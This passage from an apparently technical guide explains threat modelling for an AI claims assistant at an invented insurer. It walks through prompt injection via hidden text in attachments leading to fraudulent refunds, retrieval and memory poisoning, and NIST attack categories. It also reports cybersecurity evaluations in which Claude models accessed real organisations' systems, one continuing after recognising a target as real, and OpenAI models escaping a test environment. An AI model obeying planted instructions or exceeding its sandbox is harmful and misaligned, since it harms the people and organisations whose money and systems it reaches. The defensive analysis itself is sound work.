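Schneider and colleagues found that students analyzed applications more accurately when they had an architecture diagram. They gave 24 master's students two open-source Java applications, each made up of many small services, in two 90-minute sessions a week apart. Every student worked once with only the source code and a short description, and once with a diagram as well. The six tasks included finding a service's outgoing connections and checking whether they were encrypted. Students scored an average of 6.75 points out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, an improvement of 41% (p = 0.0025). They took about the same time in both conditions, 35 and 34 minutes.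 The improvement was largest for listing a service's outgoing connections, where the average score rose from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2. It was small when a service's name revealed the answer.

However, students could read many of these answers directly from the diagram, which had notes on ports, encryption and login mechanisms. The researchers also used the diagrams, together with the source code, to prepare the reference answers. The experiment shows that people can look things up more reliably in a correct, richly annotated diagram than in code, but it does not test what happens if the diagram is wrong.

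In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and fabricated threats and asked which were real. For students who also had a sequence diagram, the data-flow diagram had no significant effect on performance, although those students rated the data-flow diagram as more useful. Mbaka's conference slides, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2025), describe performance with and without the data-flow diagram as statistically equivalent. That is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference, which can happen because an experiment was too small.

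A pilot study for related work found hints that diagrams could do harm. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) divided 41 master's students into four groups, which received a data-flow diagram, access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), both or neither. Each student judged ten real and ten bogus threats across two scenarios: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes.

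| Material, besides the scenario | Real threats identified (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| ChatGPT only | 9.4 | 4.7 |

The groups without a diagram identified more real threats (p = 0.048). Mbaka and Tuma describe this as no major difference, although it is significant at the 0.05 threshold they used. They also report no significant difference in the number of real threats missed, which is odd because that number should be ten minus the number identified. With about ten students per group, the result is too weak to support a case against diagrams. A later four-group experiment, which Mbaka summarises on the same slides without giving figures, found no benefit from providing some additional material or from providing more of it.

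Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. One of the bogus threats in the pilot was that an outsider with no account could submit code to a GitHub repository. The researchers called it bogus because the owner can set rules that protect a branch of the code. That protection depends on a setting that a plain flow diagram wouldn't normally show. Schneider's students, by contrast, had to find out what was connected to what, and how.

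None of these experiments tested the benefit of drawing the diagram oneself, and none used an AI system. Abi-Antoun and colleagues report, from experience at Microsoft rather than measurement, that many security flaws become apparent just from having developers draw their own subsystem. For the invented insurer, it seems sensible to draw the diagram, use it to answer questions about connections, and keep the written descriptions and settings beside it for judging whether a threat is real. A table of flows may serve about as well as a picture. Mbaka and Tuma cite earlier work by Labunets and colleagues that found tables and drawings statistically equivalent for assessing security risks.

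### Comparing the drawing with the code

A diagram often records how its author thinks the system works rather than how it actually works. Abi-Antoun and colleagues encountered this problem at Microsoft, where one large project had more than 1,400 completed and reviewed diagrams. They built a tool that extracts a second diagram from the compiled program and compares it with the drawn one. Each flow can appear in both diagrams, only in the extracted one, or only in the drawn one.

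Even the diagram for Minesweeper, the small game that shipped with Windows, lacked two entry points: the Windows registry (a database of settings) and Game Explorer (which enforces parental controls).

In another trial, a security expert examined an unfamiliar part of the system that translates internet names into addresses. The existing threat model for that part referred to program files that no longer existed. The tool produced a rough diagram within minutes. An unexpected arrow in it led to a function whose documentation discouraged its use because of security loopholes, and the developers agreed to act.

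Comparing a drawing with the program needs human help. In the first attempts on part of an operating system, 11 flows matched, 44 appeared only in the program and 30 appeared only in the drawing. Most of the differences came from a poor mapping between the names in the code and those in the drawing. An hour with the developer and a few e-mails were enough to explain them all. One difference arose because a program saved its settings by launching a second program, which should have been in the threat model, though it was not a flaw. The people who built the tool ran these few trials themselves, so the results show that such errors occur but not how common they are.

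Extraction is best at finding paths that are in the code but missing from the drawing, including ones that seldom run. At the invented insurer, it might show that when the output filter times out, the action handler sends the reply straight to the mail server. Such a path is easy to leave out of the drawing because people often don't think of error handlers as part of the design.

It also misses some things. The Microsoft tool could detect that one program launched another but not what instructions it passed along. The tool could not infer trust boundaries, so it copied them from the drawing and could not find a missing one. In an AI system, the code lists every tool that the orchestrator can run, but which of them runs, and with what amount or recipient, depends on the model's output.

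Language models can also help draw the diagram. *xDECAF* (2026) presents a tool that checks a data-flow diagram against security rules, and describes current research in which language models derive initial diagrams from written requirements. This can save drawing time, but the resulting diagram describes the system that somebody asked for, so it needs the same comparison with the running system as one drawn by hand.

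### Inventories, permissions, settings and traces

Code does not reveal everything about a deployed system, so the assessor needs other checks, each suited to a different kind of error.

A component inventory is a list of the programs, models, services and machines that are actually running. Comparing it with the diagram shows which running components are missing from the diagram and which drawn components no longer exist. The invented insurer's inventory might contain a second copy of the orchestrator, left over from a trial. This copy does no work, but its account can still order refunds. Extracting the diagram from the code would not reveal it, because both copies have the same code.

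The assessor should look up granted permissions in the systems that enforce them, since a design document lists only the permissions that somebody intended to grant. This check exposes flows that are possible but not currently used. In flow 17, for instance, the action handler writes to the log. If the action handler's account can also change and delete log entries, someone who gained control of the orchestrator could erase the evidence of a fraudulent refund. The environment record does not list the account's rights over the log.

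The deployed configuration is the set of values the system currently runs with. Reading it exposes parts that are in the right place on the diagram but have the wrong setting. For example, the insurer may have tested one version of the model while the orchestrator is configured to request whichever version is newest from the host, a difference the diagram would not show.

The experiment by Schneider and colleagues suggests that diagrams have no good way to show a missing protection. A blank next to an arrow could mean that the connection is unencrypted or that nobody checked. The assessor can avoid this ambiguity by writing "no encryption, checked" with a date. It also helps to note where the evidence is. In the same experiment, students who reported using the links from the diagram to the source code in more than half of the tasks scored 315% higher on giving correct evidence than those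 who used them less. The students chose whether to use the links, so diligence may explain part of the gap. Having the diagram and its links was not enough to improve evidence scores, which averaged 2.71 out of 9 with them and 3.08 without.

A trace follows one real request through the system, for example from an e-mail's arrival to the refund. It exposes steps in the wrong order, skipped checks and unexpected content. For an AI component, the most useful part of the trace is the complete prompt, because an assessor can ask where each piece of text in it came from. Suppose a prompt at the invented insurer contains a short summary of the customer's earlier messages, and no arrow in the table accounts for it. The developers explain that the action handler saves the model's notes on each customer so that replies stay consistent. The assessor then has to add a data store for this memory, with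 one flow in (18) and one flow out (19), both carrying content that anyone could have shaped.

Random traces often miss rare paths. If one e-mail in a thousand takes an unusual route, a random sample of 100 e-mails will miss that route about 90% of the time. It is better to choose traces deliberately so that they cover every kind of attachment, every tool, a refund above €500, an e-mail in an untested language and an outage of the model's host.

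### Testing outbound connections

An outbound network test finds open connections that people believe are closed. A tester uses the orchestrator's machine and account to try to connect to destinations that should be unreachable. One of these should be a server on the open internet that the team controls, so the tester can check there whether anything arrived. The tester repeats this for every machine on the diagram and every route from each machine to the outside.

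Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) shows why this test is worth doing. It describes evaluations of how well Anthropic's Claude models can attack computer systems. The evaluations ran in simulated networks, some of which belonged to an outside partner, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left machines in Irregular's environment connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

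The earliest incidents date from April, and neither company knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems. At first it could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

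According to Anthropic, carefully validating every internet access path before the evaluations began and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company also says that both partners could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A transcript review eventually exposed the connection, about three months late. Testing for outbound access before the first run would have taken far less work than reading 141,006 runs.

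The mistaken belief about the network was also in the prompt. Because the models were told they had no internet access, they mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. Assessors should therefore check any statement about the environment in a prompt ("you are offline", "all recipients are employees") just as they would check an arrow on the diagram.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is the company's judgement of its own products, and it was still discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR when it published its account. A check of the architecture could have caught the open connection, but not the whole problem, because by Anthropic's account one model continued even after identifying a target as real in its written reasoning.

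An outbound test finds paths that are already open, but it cannot catch one that a model opens by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models got out this way, while the Claude models used a path that was already open. The test would probably have reported OpenAI's environment as closed.

In the invented insurer's environment record, the entry for network reach is still based on an unchecked design document. If the tester's own server on the internet receives the test message, the diagram is missing an arrow from the orchestrator's machine to the whole internet. That arrow crosses boundary A without passing through the mail server or the output filter.

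### Settling the differences

For each difference between the drawing and the system, someone has to decide which of the two to change. Abi-Antoun and colleagues add missing elements to the drawing, record harmless differences as exceptions with a reason, and change the code if it seriously violates the intended security design. They suggest a new security review may be necessary if there are many unexpected differences.

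The invented insurer decides to keep the memory, so it adds the new data store and flows 18 and 19 to the diagram. It switches off the forgotten copy of the orchestrator, removes permission to alter the log, pins the model version, and changes the error handler so that replies wait for the filter. It also blocks outbound connections except to the destinations in the design document and one outside time server. It records the time server as an exception, with the reason and the approver's name.

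Exceptions become outdated when the system changes. The Microsoft tool saves the details of the calls behind each exception and flags the exception as suspicious if those calls later differ. An insurer without such a tool can get part of this protection by repeating the outbound test after every network change and comparing the list of destinations with the previous one.

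## What the threat model of an AI component should contain

The diagram of the invented claims assistant shows where a stranger's text can go. The threat model adds what somebody could achieve with that text and who will deal with the threat. According to *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026), which covers AI in communication networks, a security analysis starts by stating what the adversary can access, manipulate and observe, and what counts as a successful attack. These details describe the attacker, but a developer also needs to know what to change, a tester what to try, and a manager what loss the company is accepting. A set of short records, one per threat and all with the same fields, can give each of them the information they need.

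### The fields of a threat record

| Field | What to write | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What somebody could lose, leak, corrupt or misuse | Shows what is at stake and for whom |
| Attacker and goal | Who would do this, and what result they want | A fraudster and a data thief call for different controls |
| Access | What the attacker can read, change or submit | Rules out attacks that nobody is in a position to carry out |
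| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, prompt and controls | Exposes controls that work only while they stay secret |
| Ability to adapt and retry | Number of attempts, their cost, and the feedback from each | A low success rate per attempt protects little against someone who can keep trying |
| Entry point | The flow on the diagram where the attack comes in | Gives developers a place to look |
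| Preconditions | Facts about the system that the attack depends on | Removing any one of them stops the attack |
| Action | What the AI component does wrong | Tells testers and log reviewers what to look for |
| Consequence | The harm, its size and who bears it | Makes it possible to rank the threat later |
| Existing controls | Controls that run today, with the evidence for each | Keeps planned protection from counting as real protection |
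| Assumptions | What the team relies on but has not verified | Shows when to reopen the record |
| Residual risk | What can still happen, and whether anyone has accepted it | Separates a decision from an oversight |
| Owner | A person with the authority to change the system or accept the risk | Without one, the record is only a warning |
| Test | A check that could prove the record wrong | Connects the document to the running system |

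Each record should cover one goal and one harmful action. Hidden instructions in an attachment might cause the AI component to issue a wrongful refund or send a customer's claim history to a stranger. These actions belong in separate records because the assets, controls and owners differ.

The asset and access fields are harder to fill in for AI than for ordinary software, because an attacker often has only partial power over an asset. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, all of Intel, 2025) names eight types of AI asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters, and divides an attacker's power over each into degrees. An attacker may be able to read all of an asset, read part of it, infer something about it, or only observe how often the system uses it. The degrees of power to alter an asset include making arbitrary changes, contributing to it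 and influencing it. Power over one component usually gives an attacker weaker power over the whole system.

In the invented example, a fraudster can write anything in an attachment, which lets them contribute to the prompt and influence the model's output. The insurer could intervene at any of these points: cleaning the attachment, marking the untrusted part of the prompt, or checking the resulting refund request. Recording the attacker's access as "can manipulate the AI" would hide these options.

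Preconditions and assumptions are easy to confuse. "The orchestrator extracts text that a human reader of the PDF would not see" is a precondition, because the attack fails if the developers change that behavior. "The host does not alter the model version that the insurer has pinned" is an assumption, and if it is false, the insurer's test results may no longer apply. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues want teams to state and justify their assumptions about other companies' components, even when teams cannot inspect those components at all. A contract clause or a supplier's test report is weak justification, but it is better than none.

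Several of these fields also appear in incident reports. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) built a reporting scheme for AI security incidents from calls with twelve experts. The scheme became the basis for a standard at ETSI, a European standards body. It covers a system's intended use, its supply chain, the target asset, the attack that a weakness makes possible and the security measures already in place. If an organisation uses the same headings in its threat records, it can see which entry was wrong after an incident.

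### How NIST describes an attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based way AI systems work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of these attacks, known as AI 100-2. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. For each kind, it describes attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the life-cycle stage at which the attack takes place.

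Attackers can have three goals against both kinds of AI. An availability attack disrupts the service, an integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and a privacy attack obtains restricted information. For the claims assistant, examples are an e-mail that sets off a long and pointless task, a wrongful refund, and the disclosure of another customer's claim. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, in which someone gets around restrictions on what a model may produce. The invented insurer can give this goal low priority, since other systems are easier to try for forbidden text than a claims mailbox.

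Capabilities are the things an attacker can control. For generative AI the taxonomy has four:

- Training data control means inserting or modifying some of the examples from which a model learns.
- Model control means changing the model's parameters, for instance through a public service for further training.
- Query access means sending inputs to the model and receiving its outputs.
- Resource control means modifying documents, web pages or other material that the model will take in while it runs.

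The list for predictive AI leaves out resource control but adds control of a deployed model's inputs and control of the source code. Its sixth item, "label limit", is actually a restriction. It applies to attackers who can insert training examples but cannot choose the labels.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system) through gray-box (partial knowledge) to black-box (little or nothing, with access only through the same interfaces as everyone else). Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. They also cite research showing that attackers can learn more by querying the system. In that research, a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of the secret prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The record for the claims assistant should therefore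 not rely on the prompt staying secret.

The life-cycle stage is either training or deployment. The insurer trains no models, so training-stage attacks would happen at the model's host or the host's suppliers. The insurer cannot prevent these attacks and has to treat them as assumptions.

The taxonomy's distinction between direct and indirect prompt attacks fits the claims assistant badly. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack direct if the attacker is the system's primary user and indirect if a third party plants the text in a resource. A claimant who hides instructions in their own invoice is both a user and the author of a planted document. This difference matters in practice because the claimant receives the assistant's replies and can learn from them, whereas a dishonest garage that tampers with a customer's invoice may never see the result. Recording each attacker's access and feedback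 is safer than relying on the label.

The taxonomy also has no separate heading for how often an attacker can try, which matters a great deal for an open mailbox. Suppose each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 0.5%, the lowest rate in the public prompt-injection competition described earlier. An attacker would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and these would be hard to notice by volume alone among 10,000 e-mails a day. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can change the text after each failure. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) lists one study in which indirect injections adapted to the defences got past them in at least half of cases. The gap between that figure and the competition's rates does not measure the effect of adaptation, because the set-ups differed,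 but it is still a good reason to distrust any success rate from a fixed list of attacks.

### Which deployments make each attack possible

Poisoning means corrupting a model or the data it learns from. It is possible where an organisation trains on data that outsiders can write, or starts from someone else's model. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the domains that a public dataset links to and replace their contents. A poisoned model may contain a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen trigger. Researchers have found backdoors that survive when the organisation trains the model further.

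An organisation that trains no models can still have a poisoned data store. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which an attacker could achieve several aims with a single crafted document in the store from which a model retrieved text. They class this as indirect prompt injection because it happens while the system runs. For the insurer, the equivalent is an old e-mail from a fraudster in the store of past claims.

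Evasion means altering an input so that a model produces the wrong output, as when small changes to a stop sign make a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. Any deployment is vulnerable to evasion if outsiders supply the input and a classification determines what happens next. The claims assistant would be more directly exposed if the insurer added a model that estimated repair costs from photographs, because claimants take the photographs.

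Extraction means learning enough from a model's outputs to build a copy. It mainly threatens companies that sell access to their own model, since customers can send many queries and keep the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible, but that a copy can perform about as well as the original. They add that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, which are easier to prepare when the attacker has a model to examine. In the insurance example, a fraudster may not need a copy. If the host sells the same model to the public, the fraudster can open an account and practise on it.

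Privacy attacks on training data require a model that learned from sensitive records and answers questions from outsiders. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is harmful in itself if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. According to the insurer's contract with the host, its claims are not in the model's training data. The larger danger is that the orchestrator puts past claims into the prompt, where techniques that protect training data don't protect them. Vassilev and colleagues note that people can sometimes extract database rows from a model's input by asking for them.

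Prompt injection requires the least of the attacker, who only has to write text that a generative model will take in. The attacker doesn't need the training data or the model's internals, which is why, according to *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, attacks on running models matter especially in open or service-based deployments. The recruiter's CV-scoring software described earlier is exposed in the same way. One of the questions for checking legal compliance in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is whether an organisation has protocols against "white-fonting", which is text in the same colour as the page.

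### How much access attackers have in practice

Many research papers assume that an attacker has the necessary access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023; USENIX Security 2024) checked this assumption with an anonymous survey. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered questions about whether outsiders could reach their training data, query their models, see the outputs or obtain the models. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most-studied attacks.

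| Attack | Access that outsiders would need | Share of respondents reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and the model | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs, but not the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (deducing traits of the training data) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

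Each of the six attacks was possible for at least one respondent, but access tended to be all or nothing. Of the respondents, 32.8% let outsiders only send queries and see the outputs, 25.1% gave them no access, and another 25.1% left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not report stricter access, so an assessor should not infer the level of access from the team's expertise.

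Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic. Of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents had a query limit in that range.

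Comparing ranges in this way exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works against a system that allows unlimited queries. In total, about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries. Grosse and colleagues make a similar correction for model stealing and get 28.8%. Their margin of error of around 6% is also optimistic, because it assumes a random sample, whereas they recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities. The answers are self-reported, and respondents may not know every way into their own systems. The low figure for access to training data has another weakness, because 48.1% of respondents adapted third-party models, which somebody could have poisoned beforehand.

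For the claims assistant, the bigger problem is the survey's limited coverage. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with ChatGPT or similar products, so the insurer's developers, who call another company's model, might not have qualified. The survey also left prompt injection out of the six attacks it covered.

Later publications mostly repeat the finding without measuring access again. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) relies on earlier studies to describe the same gap between research and practice. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, states that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks optimised against a model. It cites studies from 2023 and 2024 for this, and Grosse is one of its two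 lead writers. Nobody seems to have repeated the access survey for systems built on language models.

The preference for easy methods is weak reassurance about prompt injection, because hiding a sentence in a PDF takes about as much skill as writing a phishing e-mail. Pustozerova and colleagues also list officially catalogued vulnerabilities in the data, context or tools of AI agents, including products from Microsoft and GitHub. A catalogue entry establishes that a route existed, though not that criminals used it. The survey's lasting lesson is to establish access for each system individually. For the claims assistant, the environment record and the table of flows already establish most of it.

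### Failures without an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave out failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, although these can also harm an organisation. Microsoft's list of common accidents, described earlier, covers over-reliance and use outside the intended setting, but a system can also get worse while everyone uses it correctly. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with staff who monitor computer networks for attacks, showed participants five risks, including "model drift", which it defined as performance that degrades over time or no longer matches changing security conditions.

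The best reason to include such failures in the threat model is that they can disable controls that other records depend on. In the invented example, after months of sensible recommendations, the clerks might begin to approve refunds above €500 without opening the invoice. The approval step would then no longer stop an attacker, even though no attacker caused the failure. Attacks and accidents also often share a remedy. A daily limit on refunds would limit the losses from both a fraudster and a faulty data import.

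The argument for a separate safety analysis is that analysts need to ask different questions about safety failures than about security failures. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns threats from a system, from security, which concerns threats to it, and explain that security reports need more information about the attacker. For a wrong answer about a claims deadline, the fields for an attacker's access, knowledge and retries would be empty. The relevant experts would be claims lawyers and consumer advisers, who might not be at a security meeting.

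Testing differs too. If the insurer checks 3,000 randomly chosen replies and finds no wrong deadline, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one reply in 1,000 contains one. At 10,000 replies a day, that could still mean up to ten wrong deadlines daily. Random sampling can't limit the risk of fraud in the same way, because a fraudster looks for the rare input that makes the system fail and sends it on purpose.

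The boundary is less clear than either argument makes it seem. Bieringer and colleagues call an unethical use of AI fundamentally different from a security incident because there is no attacker. But their formal definition requires only that harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability goes on to hurt people, property or rights. A careless data import that corrupts policy dates could meet that definition without any attacker. The incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests are also hard to classify, because no outside attacker had directed the intrusions.

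A reasonable compromise is to keep one list and change some fields for accidental failures. The attacker field becomes the event that triggers the failure, and the fields for access, knowledge and retries become how often that event occurs and who would notice. If the failure could seriously hurt someone, the record should also point to a separate safety analysis. The wrong letter about a late claim should have one, because the policyholder who gives up has no reason to report the mistake and the insurer has no loss to investigate.

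### A complete record and a vague one

In the following record, a claimant's attachment contains hidden instructions. Both versions and all their details are invented.

| Field | Vague version | Complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Company funds and data | The insurer's money, through the refund tool |
| Attacker and goal | Hackers | A real or pretended claimant who wants a refund without a valid claim, paid into an account of their choice |
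| Access | External | Can send any e-mail with a PDF or image and receives the replies; cannot see the prompt, databases or log |
| Knowledge | (blank) | None of the prompt or controls at first; can learn from replies and may practise on the same model at the host |
| Ability to adapt and retry | (blank) | Unlimited e-mails from new addresses at almost no cost; a payment or refusal shows what worked; nothing counts attempts |
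| Entry point | E-mail | The attachment in flow 1, across boundary A; the same text can return later from past claims (flow 6) or memory (flow 19) |
| Preconditions | (blank) | Input assembly passes on text that a human reader would not see; the model's output follows it; the payment service does not compare the order with an open claim or the policyholder's account |
| Action | Prompt injection | The model's output requests a refund, and the action handler orders it (flow 12) |
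| Consequence | Financial and reputational damage | Up to €500 per successful e-mail, with no daily limit; the insurer bears the loss |
| Existing controls | Guardrails; human in the loop | €500 limit per refund (seen in payment settings); log that the action handler cannot alter (permissions checked); the host's training against injection (effect not measured) |
| Assumptions | (blank) | The host leaves the pinned model version unchanged; only the action handler and staff can order refunds |
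| Residual risk | Low | A claimant who succeeds once can repeat the attack until somebody notices; nobody has accepted this risk |
| Owner | IT security | Head of claims payments, to accept the risk or order a change by 30 November |
| Test | Annual penetration test | In a copy of the system with a dummy payment service, testers send attachments with hidden refund requests and revise them after each failure; one order without a matching claim counts as a failure |

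The vague version is hard to challenge at a meeting because everything in it is arguably true. "Guardrails" could refer to the output filter, but the filter only checks replies, and refund orders take a different route. "Human in the loop" is accurate for refunds above €500, but not for the refunds in this threat. The complete version lists neither as a control, and anyone who disagrees can check the payment settings and the table of flows.

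A developer with the vague version would probably start by rewording the prompt, since "prompt injection" sounds like a problem with the model. Judging by the preconditions in the complete version, it would be better to start with the payment service. If it accepted only orders that matched an open claim and the account on the policy record, a stranger could no longer use hidden instructions to send money to an account of their choice, whatever the model produced. A genuine policyholder could still use hidden text to inflate a refund on an open claim, so the insurer would need to revise the threat record rather than close it.

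The vague version also doesn't show whether the work is finished. An annual penetration test could find no problems even if nobody sent an attachment, and "IT security" may have no authority over the payment rules. The head of claims payments can't tell from "low" what risk they would be accepting, but can read "no daily limit" and decide whether to set one.

The entry point in the complete version affects how long the insurer needs to keep its logs, because text from an attachment can return months later. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up gradually. If the insurer deletes its logs after six months but keeps old claims for years, an investigator could find the wrongful refund but be unable to trace the e-mail that started it.

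## Finding threats from the diagram: the methods and what they miss

Assessors can only record threats they have thought of, so they search a system by a fixed procedure. They can go through the diagram element by element, or start from valuable assets, known attacks, technical layers or the actions the system takes. Each starting point makes some threats easy to find and others easy to overlook.

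### STRIDE, element by element

The six letters of STRIDE stand for spoofing (posing as another person or program), tampering (changing data or software without permission), repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that one should not have). Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), divide the method into four steps:

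1. Draw the data-flow diagram and list the security assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on a connection.
2. Look up which threat types apply to each kind of element.
3. For each match, go through a checklist of concrete threats and discard those that the assumptions rule out.
4. Write up the threats that remain.

The lookup table is short:

| Element | Threat types to consider |
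|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | All six |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

Versions differ slightly. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) also includes repudiation among the threats to data stores, because an attacker who can alter stored records can hide what happened.

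Even with the lookup table, the invented insurer's diagram produces a long list. Including the memory found in the trace, the diagram has three external entities, six processes, four data stores and 19 flows, which makes 111 pairings of an element with a threat type. At five minutes per pairing, a first pass would take more than nine hours.

Some analysts apply STRIDE to each interaction instead, meaning a flow together with the elements at both ends. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports that teams working by element took 2.27 hours on average and found 2.5 correct threats an hour. Teams working by interaction took 1.9 hours and found 3.57 an hour, but their results varied widely, and Mbaka and Tuma note that the difference in productivity was not significant. The replication also tested whether the variants were equally productive, but the data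 could not establish that they were. The researchers went too far in concluding from this that the variants are not equivalent. An assessor can reasonably choose either one.

### STRIDE on one flow of the claims assistant

In the invented example, flow 8 carries the model's reply text and tool requests from the model's host to the action handler, the part of the orchestrator that executes the requests. The table below applies all six threat types to the flow and its two ends.

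| Threat type | Possible threat on flow 8 | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone sets up a false copy of the host's service and answers in its place | How the orchestrator verifies the host's identity, and who can read the access key |
| Tampering | Someone changes a refund request on its way to the action handler | Encryption and integrity protection on the connection |
| Repudiation | After a wrongful refund, the host and the insurer disagree about what the model returned | Whether both companies' logs contain the same request number |
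| Information disclosure | The reply contains another customer's claim history | Which past claims the orchestrator can put into the prompt |
| Denial of service | The host stops answering, or one e-mail sets off an extremely long reply | Limits on time and length, and what happens when a request exceeds them |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's hidden instruction comes back as a refund request, which the action handler carries out with the insurer's rights | Whether anything besides the model's output has to confirm the refund |

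The last row contains the most worrying threat for this system, and the easiest to miss. Under the element-by-element rule, an assessor checks a data flow only for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. An assessor who stopped there could secure the connection perfectly, and the fraudulent refund request would still arrive unaltered from the genuine host. The threat should come up when the assessor reaches the action handler, which is a process, but the assessor still has to realise that a stranger may have shaped the model's output.

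The threats an assessor finds also depend on how the model is drawn. Nagaraja and Bahsi apply STRIDE to an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. They draw the model as a process, partly because they run it on their own infrastructure, so all six threat types apply. They explain that if they had used another company's model through an interface, they would have drawn it as an external entity, and the main threats would have been spoofing and repudiation. The insurer's diagram shows its hosted model as an external entity, so anyone who follows the lookup table mechanically will never consider tampering or elevation of privilege at the model. Applying all six types to a hosted model is safer, however it is drawn.

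Nagaraja and Bahsi classify prompt injection as tampering, both on the flow from the user to the web application and in the model itself. The two locations matter more than the category because they suggest different controls. Security staff can filter the input, and data scientists can train the model to resist injection.

Some of their scoping decisions would be risky for the insurer. They generally exclude components inside a trust boundary from direct analysis, so they would skip the store of past claims, which contains old e-mails from strangers. They also assume that the model's output is trustworthy and leave over-reliance on it out of scope, so their analysis would miss the wrong letter about a late claim.

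### Missed threats in ordinary software

Older evidence on what STRIDE users overlook comes from ordinary software with no AI component. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams worked from about 50 pages of documentation to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers, whose design had no security mechanisms yet. In the third year, 16 students analysed a similar system that already had login and permission controls. The researchers concluded that STRIDE is not hard to learn but is relatively time-consuming, and that many threats go undetected.

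The students were new to the method and worked without software support, so experienced analysts might do better. But many teams that build AI systems also have no experienced threat modeller, and the students had more complete documentation than an assessor can usually expect.

The order of work may affect which threats people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether the attacks were feasible. Those who considered it last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The insurer's team has 111 pairings to review, so it would do well to start with the elements that can move money or disclose claims, before its attention fades.

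### Starting from assets

Every arrow in a flow diagram looks the same, although a prompt full of medical details deserves more attention than a status message. Asset-centred methods start with what is worth protecting. One of them, STRIDE-AI (Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani, 2021), covers the assets of a machine-learning project from data collection through training to deployment. The analyst describes how each asset could fail, decides which security property the failure would violate (such as authenticity, integrity or confidentiality), and derives a threat from the violation. For example, wrong labels in training records violate integrity, and the threat is that somebody changes the labels on purpose.

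von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, object that analysts have to do all of this mapping by hand, and that STRIDE-AI's creators tried it on a single use case without any users. Their own tool, ThreatFinderAI, automates part of the work:

1. The user names the business purpose, the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
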